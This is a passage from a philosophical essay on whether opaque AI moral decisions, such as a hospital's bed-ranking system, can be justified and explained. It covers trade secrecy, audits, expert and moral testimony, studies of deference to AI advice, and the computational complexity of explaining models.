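Suppose the firm that sold the hospital its system knows from its own tests that the system ranked Ben first because of his chance of survival. The firm refuses to answer questions, and its contract forbids the hospital to examine the system. The firm's silence, like the judge's seal, doesn't change what supports the decision or what it was based on.

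Warrant now differs from person to person. The firm's engineers have seen what the ranking depended on. The doctor may have only a test score from a brochure, and the family have only the hospital's assurance. Outsiders can learn more about COMPAS, because they can compare its scores with later arrests without seeing the formula. New York's criminal justice agency did this and judged the program's accuracy satisfactory. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, which Northpointe disputes. No later event would show that Ben *ought* to have had the bed, since his survival would show only that he could benefit from it. So secrecy deprives outsiders of more warrant when the verdict is moral.

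No one is answerable, at least for the system's own reasons. The hospital shares the blame with the firm because it chose to buy a system it would not be able to explain.

Secrecy can also indirectly weaken the support for a system's decisions. Rubel and colleagues describe how the Red Cross refused a job to an Arkansas woman with no criminal history because a background-checking company had confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who faced drug charges. The person concerned is often the first to notice such a mistake. If nobody tells her what is in the file, the mistake remains, and more people get decisions that no good reason supports. But this effect concerns many decisions taken together. If a secret system has its facts right about Ben, its secrecy alone doesn't make its ranking of him wrong.

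Rubel and colleagues argue that an explanation would still matter if it came too late for Ana. They distinguish *practical agency*, the ability to act on one's values, from *cognitive agency*, the ability to make up one's own mind about what has happened in one's life. The Arkansas woman needed information to correct her records. Arroyo learned the reasons too late to use them, but she still had a claim to know that an automated check had kept her son out and had taken no account of his condition. On this view, Ana's family have a claim to the reasons even after her death, though other considerations may outweigh it.

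### Publicity

The argument so far treats secrecy as a wrong to one family, but political philosophers have a broader objection. John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice, meaning roughly that members of a society should know the principles that govern their shared institutions and know that others accept them too. Secret priorities for allotting hospital beds would fail that condition, however good they were. It is less clear that secret weights would fail it if they only applied priorities that everyone knew.

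Lazar's argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* also applies to the weights. He defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Good ends are not normally enough to make the use of power permissible. The powerful must also follow proper procedures, and the people subject to their power must have authorised them. Lazar infers a publicity requirement, that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that these conditions hold.

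Lazar gives several arguments for this step. People cannot hold officials to a standard if they cannot tell whether the officials are meeting it. They also do not stand as equals with those who rule them if they cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals. And authorising someone to act in secret is like consenting without knowing what you are consenting to. Lazar imagines a town that picks a thousand litter constables at random by computer, notifies only the constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you cannot know that she is a constable, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey. A good justification for the order ("litter is bad for the town") would not help, because it doesn't show who gave her the right to issue it.

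A public list of names would solve the town's problem, though, without anyone publishing the program that picked them. The example shows that people must be able to see who may exercise power, but not that they must be able to see how each decision is made. Lazar supports this further claim by arguing that designing such a system involves many small value judgments, which the officials who use it then make in everyone's name. This seems right about COMPAS, where one such judgment was how to treat gender, and nobody in court could establish how the system treated it. It is even more plausible for systems that learn to make moral judgments, since a system that ranks patients for a hospital bed consists almost entirely of judgments about what matters.

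A defender of the hospital might reply that patients happily take drugs that work for reasons nobody understands. Lazar answers that trials check a drug's results, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and patient and doctor share interests. But when the hospital chooses between two patients, no trial can establish who ought to have the bed, and the hospital's interest in using it well conflicts with Ana's interest in getting it.

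If Lazar is right, a hospital that relies on a secret ranking does something wrong even when the ranking is good. But his conclusion is about the hospital's right to decide this way, so it doesn't show that Ana should have had the bed. He also allows that a sufficiently important goal can justify power that doesn't meet his standards. He thinks the hospital owes its explanation chiefly to the political community, rather than to Ana's family. The community must be able to get an explanation of the system when it asks, but it need not receive one for every decision.

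### Can a confidential audit restore answerability?

Lazar grants that some secrecy has a purpose, since businesses could manipulate a search engine if they knew exactly how it worked, and an army can't explain its targeting to the enemy. He proposes explaining such systems to the public's representatives in a secure setting. Europe's data protection authorities are already suited to the job. By law, they can demand all the information they need from a company, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy during and after their time in office.

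Suppose an independent auditor examines the ranking system on these terms and reports that it ignores postcodes and relies mainly on chance of survival. Ana's family now have useful second-hand warrant. If the auditor answers to the public, the public has much of what Lazar says the hospital owes it. But the family, like people who know that an oracle is reliable, still can't dispute how the system weighed Ana's own prospects, because the auditor has told them only about the system in general.

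Lazar's military example doesn't show this difference, because the army owes the enemy no explanation. Ana's family aren't the hospital's adversaries, and explaining the decision to an official doesn't give them the explanation they are owed. But a confidential audit can lead to an answer for the person affected, not just a certificate. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling, the authority or court that sees the secret also decides how much of it that person may see. EU rules for litigation over stolen trade secrets offer another model. A judge may limit access to confidential documents to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyer. A similar rule would let one relative and a lawyer hear why Ben came first, and object, without anything being made public.

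An audit restores answerability if it gives the people affected the reasons for the decision and someone hears their objections. Otherwise it gives them warrant at best. How much warrant it gives depends on the auditor's independence. Northpointe's rejected brief might have taught the Wisconsin justices a good deal, but Northpointe stood to gain from their approval.

### Publishing the intended values

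Companies that keep their weights secret may still disclose their aims. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. These documents partly meet the requirement of publicity, because outsiders can argue that a stated value is mistaken or that an answer doesn't match the document. Loomis had no such document on the question of gender.

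They give much less help with a particular verdict. A model may fail to learn what its makers wrote down, and reading the document won't reveal where it failed. General principles also don't settle hard cases. If a document requires a model to be both honest and kind, either verdict on a white lie may agree with it. Even an accurate document would describe what the makers intended, whereas the Court of Justice required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the principles it had actually applied. CK already had a stated principle, equal weighting, but it did not explain why she couldn't get a phone contract.

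The hospital could publish a rule that the bed goes to the patient more likely to survive, regardless of where either lives. If Ana's family then learned that Ben's postcode had put him first, the hospital could not answer their complaint. But the rule would not help them find this out, and Ben might have come first even if his postcode had not counted.

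## The observer's lack of expertise

Suppose the firm publishes the weights and the training data, and sends Ana's family a full record of how the system compared her with Ben, but the family can't understand any of it. The system is now opaque to them because of their *lack of expertise*, meaning they don't have the training to understand what the firm has disclosed. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy, but that name fits only one of the two gaps such an observer can have. In the *technical gap*, she cannot read the code or the statistics, so she cannot tell what the system did. In the *moral gap*, she knows which consideration decided the matter but does not see why it should count.

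### Closing one gap at a time

Suppose the files do show, to anyone trained to read them, that the ranking depended on chance of survival. Ana's sister learns enough statistics to work this out. She finds that the system rated Ben's chance at 80 per cent and Ana's at 20, and that with equal chances Ana would have come first because she had waited longer. The sister now has the expertise to read the files, but learning more statistics will not explain why a better chance should outweigh a longer wait.

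Ana's brother talks to the hospital chaplain instead. The chaplain explains that a bed given to someone who will probably die anyway is likely to save nobody, while the other patient loses a good chance of living. The brother sees the point and would say the same if the names were reversed. But he cannot read the files, so for all he knows the system chose by postcode. He understands a good reason for the decision but doesn't know whether the system used it.

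In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly distinguish an algorithm's transparency, meaning that people can inspect its workings, from its justifiability, meaning that it can help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability does more for fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions. The brother's position shows a drawback of choosing justifiability alone, since an explanation of why a decision is correct can establish support but not basis.

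Someone can remain unconvinced without lacking moral understanding. The sister may understand why survival matters and still think that waiting matters more. In that case she disagrees with the hospital, and it should consider her objection rather than try to teach her why survival matters.

Hospital staff have these gaps too. The doctor on duty probably can't read the code, and the engineers may never have thought about why survival should outweigh waiting. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, think that virtually no user will be an expert in both the system and the field where she uses it. Like secrecy, the gaps directly threaten only warrant and answerability.

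### Relying on experts one cannot check

Philosophers call the doctor's position epistemic dependence. John Hardwig, who made the term familiar in 1985, asked whether a person can rationally believe something when only someone else has the evidence for it. Suppose an engineer has tested the ranking system and has good reasons to believe it tracks survival. The doctor doesn't have those reasons and couldn't assess them if she did, but she has good reason to believe that the engineer has them. Hardwig held that this can be enough to make her belief rational. He added that she would often be less rational if she insisted on working it out herself, because her untrained opinion is more likely to be wrong. Scientists depend on one another in the same way, and one of his examples was a physics paper with ninety-nine authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

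The doctor can therefore still have warrant despite the technical gap, provided she relies on the right expert. Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose the firm's engineer tells Ana's family that the ranking tracks survival, and a consultant the family has hired says that it tracks postcode. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the family could use to choose between them.

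- They can listen to the two *argue*. They can't assess the premises, but they may notice that one of them keeps answering objections and the other keeps changing the subject.
- They can ask how many other experts *agree* with each. Goldman warned that extra voices add little if they would have followed their leader whatever he said, as ten engineers at the same firm might.
- They can look at *credentials* and at what other people in the field think of each expert.
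- They can look for *interests*. The firm wants to sell its system, and the family are paying the consultant.
- They can look at each expert's *track record*.

Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes use an expert's track record, even though this requires knowing which of the expert's past answers were right. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to a field of expertise and a novice cannot determine whether it is true. A statement can be esoteric at one time and not at another. Only an astronomer can work out that there will be an eclipse next year, but on the day anyone can see whether the prediction was right.

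Claims about how the ranking system works can often be tested in a similar way. If the consultant is right, changing only the postcode in Ben's file should sometimes change the ranking, and the family can see this without reading any code. They have no comparable way to check the claim that Ben *ought* to have the bed.

### Is a trusted intermediary enough?

An expert can help the family in two ways. She can examine the system and vouch for it, which gives them warrant, as a confidential audit would. Or she can act as an interpreter, much as a court interpreter does for a defendant who doesn't speak the language. Suppose she tells them that Ana's low score came mostly from a kidney test on Tuesday, and they reply that the laboratory repeated the test on Wednesday and the result was normal. She takes this to the hospital, which reconsiders the ranking. The family still cannot read the files,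 but they have had the reasons and contested them, which is all that answerability requires.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is less confident about this kind of help. She argues that two ways of explaining governments' algorithms, disclosing how they work and telling people what would have changed the result, both leave the public problematically dependent on AI experts. This could happen to Ana's family. "She would have come first with a better kidney result" is a simple sentence, but an expert chose it from many true ones, and the family can't tell what the expert left out.

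This seems to be an argument about who the interpreter works for. A family who can dismiss their interpreter, or consult a second one, depend on experts much as they would depend on a lawyer. If the only person who can read the files works for the hospital, the family have little protection against being told only what suits the hospital.

Even a faithful interpreter makes up only for the family's lack of technical knowledge. If they ask why survival should outweigh waiting time and she says that the ethicists are satisfied, she has gone back to vouching for the judgment instead of explaining it.

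### What demands for explanation do to experts

Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that always requiring experts to explain themselves in terms outsiders can follow has drawbacks. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark, in her 2002 Reith Lectures, that demands for transparency can encourage evasion and half-truths. On Nguyen's reading, experts whose real reasons are inaccessible to outsiders will invent other reasons for public use. He thinks the damage can go further, because experts may start to *act* only in ways they can justify to non-experts.

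His example is Charity Navigator, an organisation that rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, its key measure was overhead, the share of donations a charity spends on running itself. Low overhead looks thrifty, and any donor can understand it. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff and administration, in some cases so far that they could no longer work properly.

Something similar could happen at the hospital. An experienced doctor may be able to tell that a patient is getting worse before the chart shows it, but be unable to explain to a family how she can tell. If she has to defend every ranking to outsiders, she will be tempted to go by the chart. Her decisions will then be easier to question, but some of them will be worse. A system that learns from her rankings will learn the ones that were easiest to defend. So lack of expertise can affect support and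 basis after all, because experts try to accommodate it.

Nguyen agrees that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and he does not want to abolish it. But he thinks it conflicts with expertise and that people must decide case by case which to sacrifice. He also finds transparency less intrusive when experts answer to other experts in their field.

But experts may also underestimate what outsiders can understand. Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90 per cent of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though Moore says they had no good evidence for this. So when a hospital says that a family could not understand its reasons, someone outside the hospital should check. The claim would be hard to believe in Ana's case, since the brother followed the chaplain without difficulty. Nguyen's argument is also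 weaker here because he is mainly concerned with simplified measures published for everyone, whereas the family are asking about one decision.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

A person with a moral gap can try to get round it by accepting someone else's word for the verdict. Philosophers call what the other person says moral testimony, and relying on it moral deference. Howell's phone app for moral questions was an extreme case. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses a more ordinary one, taken from Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys meat and has realised that eating it raises moral issues, but she doesn't think about them further. When a friend she knows to be reliable tells her that eating meat is wrong, she believes it.

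Many philosophers find this disturbing. Hills objects that Eleanor lacks *moral understanding*, a grasp of why the act is wrong, though she allows that testimony can give people moral knowledge. For Hills, moral understanding is largely a set of abilities, including putting the explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in similar but not identical cases. Eleanor could not say whether her friend's verdict extends to oysters. A doctor who accepts "Ben comes first" on trust has no basis for choosing tomorrow between two other patients with equal chances.

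Hills's objection bears on answerability, because the doctor has no reasons to give Ana's family, and on the basis of the doctor's own decision. It doesn't affect support or warrant. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that critics often put the complaint in terms of moral worth, which an action at least partly lacks if the person's basis for it is that someone told her it was right. But if Eleanor's friend reached her view for good reasons, those reasons are still an indirect basis for what Eleanor does. A verdict can therefore have a basis that the person acting on it doesn't grasp.

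The value of understanding also doesn't show that people should refuse testimony. *Testimony and Moral Understanding (2013)*, a short blog post, makes this point and adds that relying on testimony can be one stage of a continuing inquiry. For example, Eleanor can stop eating meat today because her friend said it was wrong, and work out why later.

In a passage that Sliwa quotes, Sarah McGrath observes that we readily defer to others about geography and science. If there were deep moral facts that some people were better placed to discover, deferring to those people should seem no stranger. McGrath thinks that the strangeness of moral deference is a difficulty for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. This difficulty for a theory of morality does not by itself show that any decision lacks one of the four properties. But Zhuang, in *Moral testimony*,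 also cites her for the worry that we may have no reliable way of identifying moral experts, and this does threaten warrant. Goldman's test of checking an expert's track record is of little use here, because no event like an eclipse will ever settle who was right. Some of his other tests still work, since we can hear an adviser argue and see whether she has something to gain.

Sliwa thinks moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. Her examples are people asking for advice. An engaged couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer parents to pay more for the wedding. Susan can't decide whether her friends' pranks on a new girl amount to bullying. Each of them asks a friend, and nobody finds this odd. Sliwa gives two reasons why it is sensible. The friend may not share the asker's bias, such as Susan's wish to think well of her own friends. Or the friend may be better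 at telling such cases apart, as a radiologist who has seen many X-rays can distinguish a disease from a smudge.

She explains the disturbing cases differently. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. On her account, this troubles us because he needed to ask.

Sliwa's defence works for warrant, since people often have good grounds for trusting a friend's moral judgment over their own, but it does not help with answerability, just as citing the oracle did not.

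Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, proposes an intermediate view that she calls speculative. On this view, moral testimony can give knowledge when it is true but can never justify a false moral belief, because the hearer always has other evidence against that belief. If so, a doctor who trusts a reliable system has warrant when its moral verdict is right but not when it is wrong. The doctor could hardly use this as a guide, since the two cases may look the same to her at the time.

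Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, thinks critics should look at repeated deference instead of single cases. She argues that repeated deference is bad, though other considerations may outweigh this, because it replaces the deliberation by which people exercise and develop their ability to decide what to do. A hospital's doctors could become worse at making decisions even if every decision the hospital made was correct. The harm from repeated deference is not one of the four faults that Ana's family could allege.

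All these arguments apply to a human adviser as much as to a machine. A doctor who defers to an ethics professor understands no more than one who defers to the system. But some of the arguments are stronger when the adviser is a machine. A system that learned from the ethics committee's rankings will tend to share the committee's biases, so it cannot help the committee the way an impartial friend helps Susan. Covaci's worry is also more serious, because a hospital can consult a machine about every bed, and few people ask a friend for advice that often.

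*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) contrasts telling someone that it is raining with pointing at the window. Someone who looks for herself need not rely on the person who pointed. In another of its examples, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back to her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A machine's text could similarly close a doctor's moral gap by bringing up a consideration that she then weighs for herself, even if the machine's verdict was not based on it. The machine's reliability matters much more if she takes the verdict on trust.

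### What people do with a model's moral advice

Researchers can test whether people weigh the reasons or just accept the verdict. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report three studies from the University of Kent with UK participants. The studies used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a scale from −50, the selfish option, to 50, the altruistic one.

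In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of it, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author had no detectable effect on this gap, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record matters. Participants answered a dilemma and then asked their own questions of "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to one person who asked about lazy teammates. Participants then saw the dilemma again with a sensible-sounding passage of advice, and their answers moved 18.5 points on average. People who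 had met the useless version thought much less of it, but the researchers found no sign that its advice moved them less.

In the third study, 663 people used only the helpful version, and all of them got advice to take the selfish option. Some read a recommendation with plausible reasons, some read one followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some read one with absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. In the first two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, and the plausible reasons were no more persuasive than the restatement. The absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points the other way, a result the researchers had not predicted and treat with caution. They conclude that people defer to a model's moral advice as long as it seems good enough.

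The evidence for this is only suggestive. The restatement mentioned the $300 offer, so readers could easily have inferred the selfish reason themselves. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller effect of reasons. But Landes and colleagues point to an independent study by Krügel and others, also from 2026, in which adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma made no difference either. If the pattern holds, a hospital can't close its doctors' moral gap just by printing reasons beside each ranking, because a doctor may read the reasons, find nothing wrong with them and still follow the ranking out of deference to it.

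Wood and Rebera argue that people who cannot see inside a system can still come to know it, as a handler knows an animal, by learning what it does well and how it looks when it is about to fail. Their paper is philosophical, with mostly military examples and no experiments. They hold that users should not deploy a system without at least a minimal understanding of how it functions and what mistakes it might make, and that even users with that understanding should by default not use it. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload deplete. On their account, a commander should turn to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions ahead and no subordinate or more predictable system could take the load.

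This is a demanding account of warrant, and the second Kent study raises a problem for it. The participants were familiar with AdviceAI, and many had good reason to think it useless, yet its advice apparently influenced them as much as it influenced anyone else. Wood and Rebera could fairly answer that online volunteers with nothing at stake are not trained commanders. Their proposal then depends on the training, which would have to teach people both to have doubts and to act on them. They also rely on tired people to notice how tired they are, although they expect superiors to step in when someone can't.

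By their rule, the doctor on duty should not have used the ranking system unless she had nearly reached the limits of her own judgment. She had one bed and two files, so she could have read both files, decided for herself, and told Ana's family why.

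## Computational complexity

A doctor choosing which of two patients gets a bed can read both files, but a transplant service with 50 organs and 50 patients can't examine every option. There are 50! ways to give each patient one organ, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 10⁴⁸ years. Disclosing the program or teaching people statistics wouldn't shorten this search. The obstacle is *computational complexity*, meaning how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem, whoever does the work.

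Critics who call a moral machine too complex to justify may mean that the moral problem is too hard to solve exactly, that the system is too hard to explain, or that nobody can determine in advance how it will behave in general. These claims are independent. Delphi answers questions quickly but is hard to explain. The organ-matching method is explained in textbooks, even though it must choose among 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible answers.

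### Polynomial time, NP-hard, undecidable

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces the subject with the example of choosing a salad from a salad bar. If you take every ingredient you like, a bar with 1,000 ingredients requires 1,000 judgments. But you may like pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately and hate them together. To be sure of the best salad, you would have to consider every combination, and *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 of them. With 30 ingredients, that is over a billion salads, which would take 34 years at one per second. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years (Stenseke mistakenly writes 37 billion). A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

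Computer scientists measure a method's running time in steps rather than seconds. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps never exceeds a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They treat this as the rough limit of what is feasible. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. For example, it may be hard to find numbers in a long list that add up to exactly 1,000, but it is easy to check a proposed set by adding them. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time methods for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody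 has proved it.

A problem is *undecidable* if no method can answer it correctly for every input, however long the method runs. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.

These labels describe the worst-case behavior of a whole family of cases, so a small case, such as a salad bar with five ingredients, is still easy to solve. Stenseke adds that a method needing *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would count as polynomial but be useless, and that people can solve many NP-hard problems quickly when some part of the input is small or when they accept a nearly optimal answer.

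### Fifty organs and fifty patients

The transplant problem is computationally easy. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be a score for giving organ *i* to patient *j*, perhaps the years of life it would add plus a bonus for a long wait. The service wants the assignment with the highest total score. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds it without checking the assignments one by one. The number of steps grows as *n*³, where *n* is the number of patients, so 50 patients take on the order of 125,000 steps.

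Nobody on the ward is going to follow 125,000 steps, but nobody needs to. The method also yields 100 numbers known as prices, a price *u*ᵢ for each organ and a price *v*ⱼ for each patient, such that

*u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ ≥ *s*ᵢⱼ for every organ *i* and every patient *j*.

Suppose a program assigns 50 organs to 50 patients and also gives each organ and each patient a number, so that the two numbers for any pair add up to at least that pair's score. Any assignment uses each organ and each patient once, so its total score can't exceed the sum of all 100 numbers. If the proposed assignment's total equals that sum, no other assignment can beat it. A clerk can check this with 2,500 comparisons, one for each possible pair, and one sum. At ten seconds a comparison, that takes about seven hours, and the clerk doesn't have to trust the program or know how it found the numbers.

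With two organs, the proof that an allocation is optimal takes only a few lines. Organ 1 scores 9 with Carla and 8 with David, and organ 2 scores 7 with Carla and 3 with David. Giving Carla organ 1, her better match, makes a total of 9 + 3 = 12, while giving her organ 2 makes 8 + 7 = 15. The proof that 15 is the maximum uses four numbers: 6 for organ 1, 1 for organ 2, 6 for Carla and 2 for David. Each organ's number plus each patient's number is at least the score for that pair, so no allocation can total more than 6 + 1 + 6 + 2 = 15.

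The prices can also be used to answer a complaint from a single patient. Suppose Carla asks why she didn't get organ 1. The organ's price and hers add up to 12, which is 3 more than her score of 9. Any assignment that gave her the organ would therefore lower the total by at least 3, which she can also check.

She can still dispute the scores of 9, 8, 7 and 3. Someone decided that years of life count, how to weigh them against waiting time, and whose estimates to use. Someone also decided to maximize the total score, though a high total can leave one patient with a nearly useless organ. The service could instead maximize the lowest score, and an efficient method exists for that as well. If a learned system supplied the scores, the prices would prove that the assignment was the best one given numbers that perhaps nobody could defend.

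The problem becomes NP-hard if each patient needs both a heart and a kidney, and the score depends on how well the two organs and the patient suit one another. Nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a plan for this problem is the best. The clerk can still prove an upper limit on the score if she has a number for each heart, kidney and patient. She checks, for each of the 125,000 possible combinations, that the three numbers add up to at least the combination's score. If they do, no plan can score more than the sum of all the numbers. If the service's plan reaches 97 per cent of that sum, its score is at most 3 per cent below the best possible, even if nobody ever finds the best plan.

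### When the moral problem is hard

Stenseke applies the same measure to ethical theories. He starts with consequentialism, the family of views that judge actions by their outcomes. To simplify the agent's task, he gives it an oracle that instantly reports the value of any outcome. Choosing the best of *n* single actions then takes about *n* questions, and choosing the best plan of up to two actions takes about *n*². But if a plan may combine any number of actions, and their joint value may differ from the sum of their separate values, the agent must ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If the order matters too, the number grows even faster. Four possible actions allow 15 combinations or 64 ordered plans, while fifteen allow 32,767 combinations or about 3.6 trillion ordered plans.

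Stenseke concludes from these results, and from others about rules, logic and learning, that perfect moral machines are impossible. The conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfect". Moral theorists may object that people need only act permissibly, and that a doctor who overlooks the best of 3.6 trillion plans has done nothing wrong. Stenseke anticipates this and replies that someone would then have to say how far short of the best is acceptable, a question he leaves aside. His reply is fair, but a hospital can answer that question in a particular case, as the service with the 97 per cent plan could. Many moral questions also involve no search of this kind, such as whether it is rude to run a blender at 5am, which requires judging only one action.

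Computational difficulty does matter for learned moral judgment, though. A network like Delphi performs about the same number of multiplications on a hard question as on an easy one of the same length. If finding the best plan takes a search that grows exponentially, the network isn't doing that search, and it will sometimes recommend a worse plan. Its verdict may then lack support. But this fault comes from the difficulty of the problem, so it would remain even if everyone could understand the weights, and an ethics committee would be no better able to search the same 3.6 trillion plans.

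### The cost of explaining a verdict

Explaining a verdict is itself a computational problem. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses how hard that problem is for three kinds of model. Each takes a list of yes-or-no features and returns yes or no. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart in which no route repeats a question (a decision tree is one example). A *perceptron* adds up weighted features and returns yes if the total is above a cut-off, like the two-feature formula that nearly matched COMPAS. A *multilayer perceptron* is a simple neural network built from layers of such sums.

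Suppose a toy perceptron gives a patient 4 points for good lungs, 2 for having no other illness and 1 for waiting more than a day, and admits anyone with at least 5 points. Ben has all three, so he gets 7. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is to one feature, his lungs, since without those points he would have 3. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Good lungs alone are not sufficient, since 4 is below 5, but good lungs and no other illness are, and so are good lungs and a long wait. Even this small model allows two equally short explanations of why Ben was admitted, and whoever explains the decision has to choose one.

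| Question about a verdict | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

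In a coNP problem, a "no" has a short proof but a "yes" may not. In a Σ₂ᵖ problem, a "yes" has a short proof that a machine could check quickly if it could solve any NP problem in a single step. #P consists of the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Computer scientists believe both Σ₂ᵖ and #P contain problems harder than any in NP.

Neural networks predictably come out worst or joint worst on every question, but finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, a standard example of a transparent model. Exact counting is hard for perceptrons, although a fast method can approximate the count as closely as desired, which is impossible for networks under standard assumptions. So "transparent" models are easy to explain only for some kinds of explanation. Barceló and colleagues also showed, under a further assumption about complexity classes, that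 finding a few changes that reverse a verdict is harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. They don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people can understand. Later work applies this kind of analysis to other models. For example, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers models that combine many smaller ones.

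The classes matter to Ana's family because some explanations are easier to check than others. If the hospital says that Ana would have come first with a better kidney result, anyone with access to the system can change the result and run it once to check. If the hospital says that Ben's lungs and six other entries determined the decision regardless of the other entries in the records, a single counterexample would refute the claim, but confirming it could be infeasible. With 100 yes-or-no entries, seven of them fixed, there are 2⁹³ ways to fill in the others, or about 10²⁸. The theorems also don't excuse Dun & Bradstreet from explaining CK's credit rating, because it could tell her about a change that would have helped her without finding the smallest such change.

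### Searching the network for the part responsible

Explanations like those above treat the model as a black box and vary its inputs. Another approach looks inside the model for a *circuit*, a small set of neurons responsible for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies many versions of this search in multilayer perceptrons, which are also part of today's language models.

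A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that still gives the network's output when the rest are deleted. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete for a single case, such as the comparison of Ana and Ben, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all possible cases at once. Finding a small set of neurons whose deletion would change the verdict is also NP-complete, and counting the sufficient circuits is #P-complete. Keeping the network shallow doesn't make these problems tractable, and neither does accepting approximate answers to the search problems, under any of the five definitions of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues tried. In related work on brains and artificial networks, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) argues that the hardness remains even for a researcher with complete access to the network. So a hospital could eliminate secrecy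 and lack of expertise and still face this difficulty.

Some searches take only polynomial time. One is finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs, say patients with pneumonia, and weakly to another. Another is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the verdict and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, though others may be unnecessary. Such a circuit can be found by deleting neurons one at a time. The whole network gives the verdict and we assume the empty one doesn't, so the verdict must change at some step. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal, and the neuron deleted next is the indispensable one. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components whose loss makes little difference, gives interesting results because it is suited to this easier problem. They think this also helps explain why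 circuits that look right on test cases often fail on others.

Newer methods haven't overturned these results. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, a polynomial-time method for language models, but such a method is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in every network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Adolfi and colleagues, presents methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees.

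These hardness results all concern the worst case. Given the usual assumptions, they rule out a fast method that works on *every* network, but the hospital's own network might still be easy to explain. Training might produce networks with an internal structure that makes them easier to explain, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also point out that an NP-complete search can be translated into a logic problem that existing programs often handle well. A model with only ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible inputs, few enough to try them all.

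### Can anyone decide in advance whether a machine is moral?

Some writers go beyond complexity and argue that no one can ever establish that a machine will behave well. They rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

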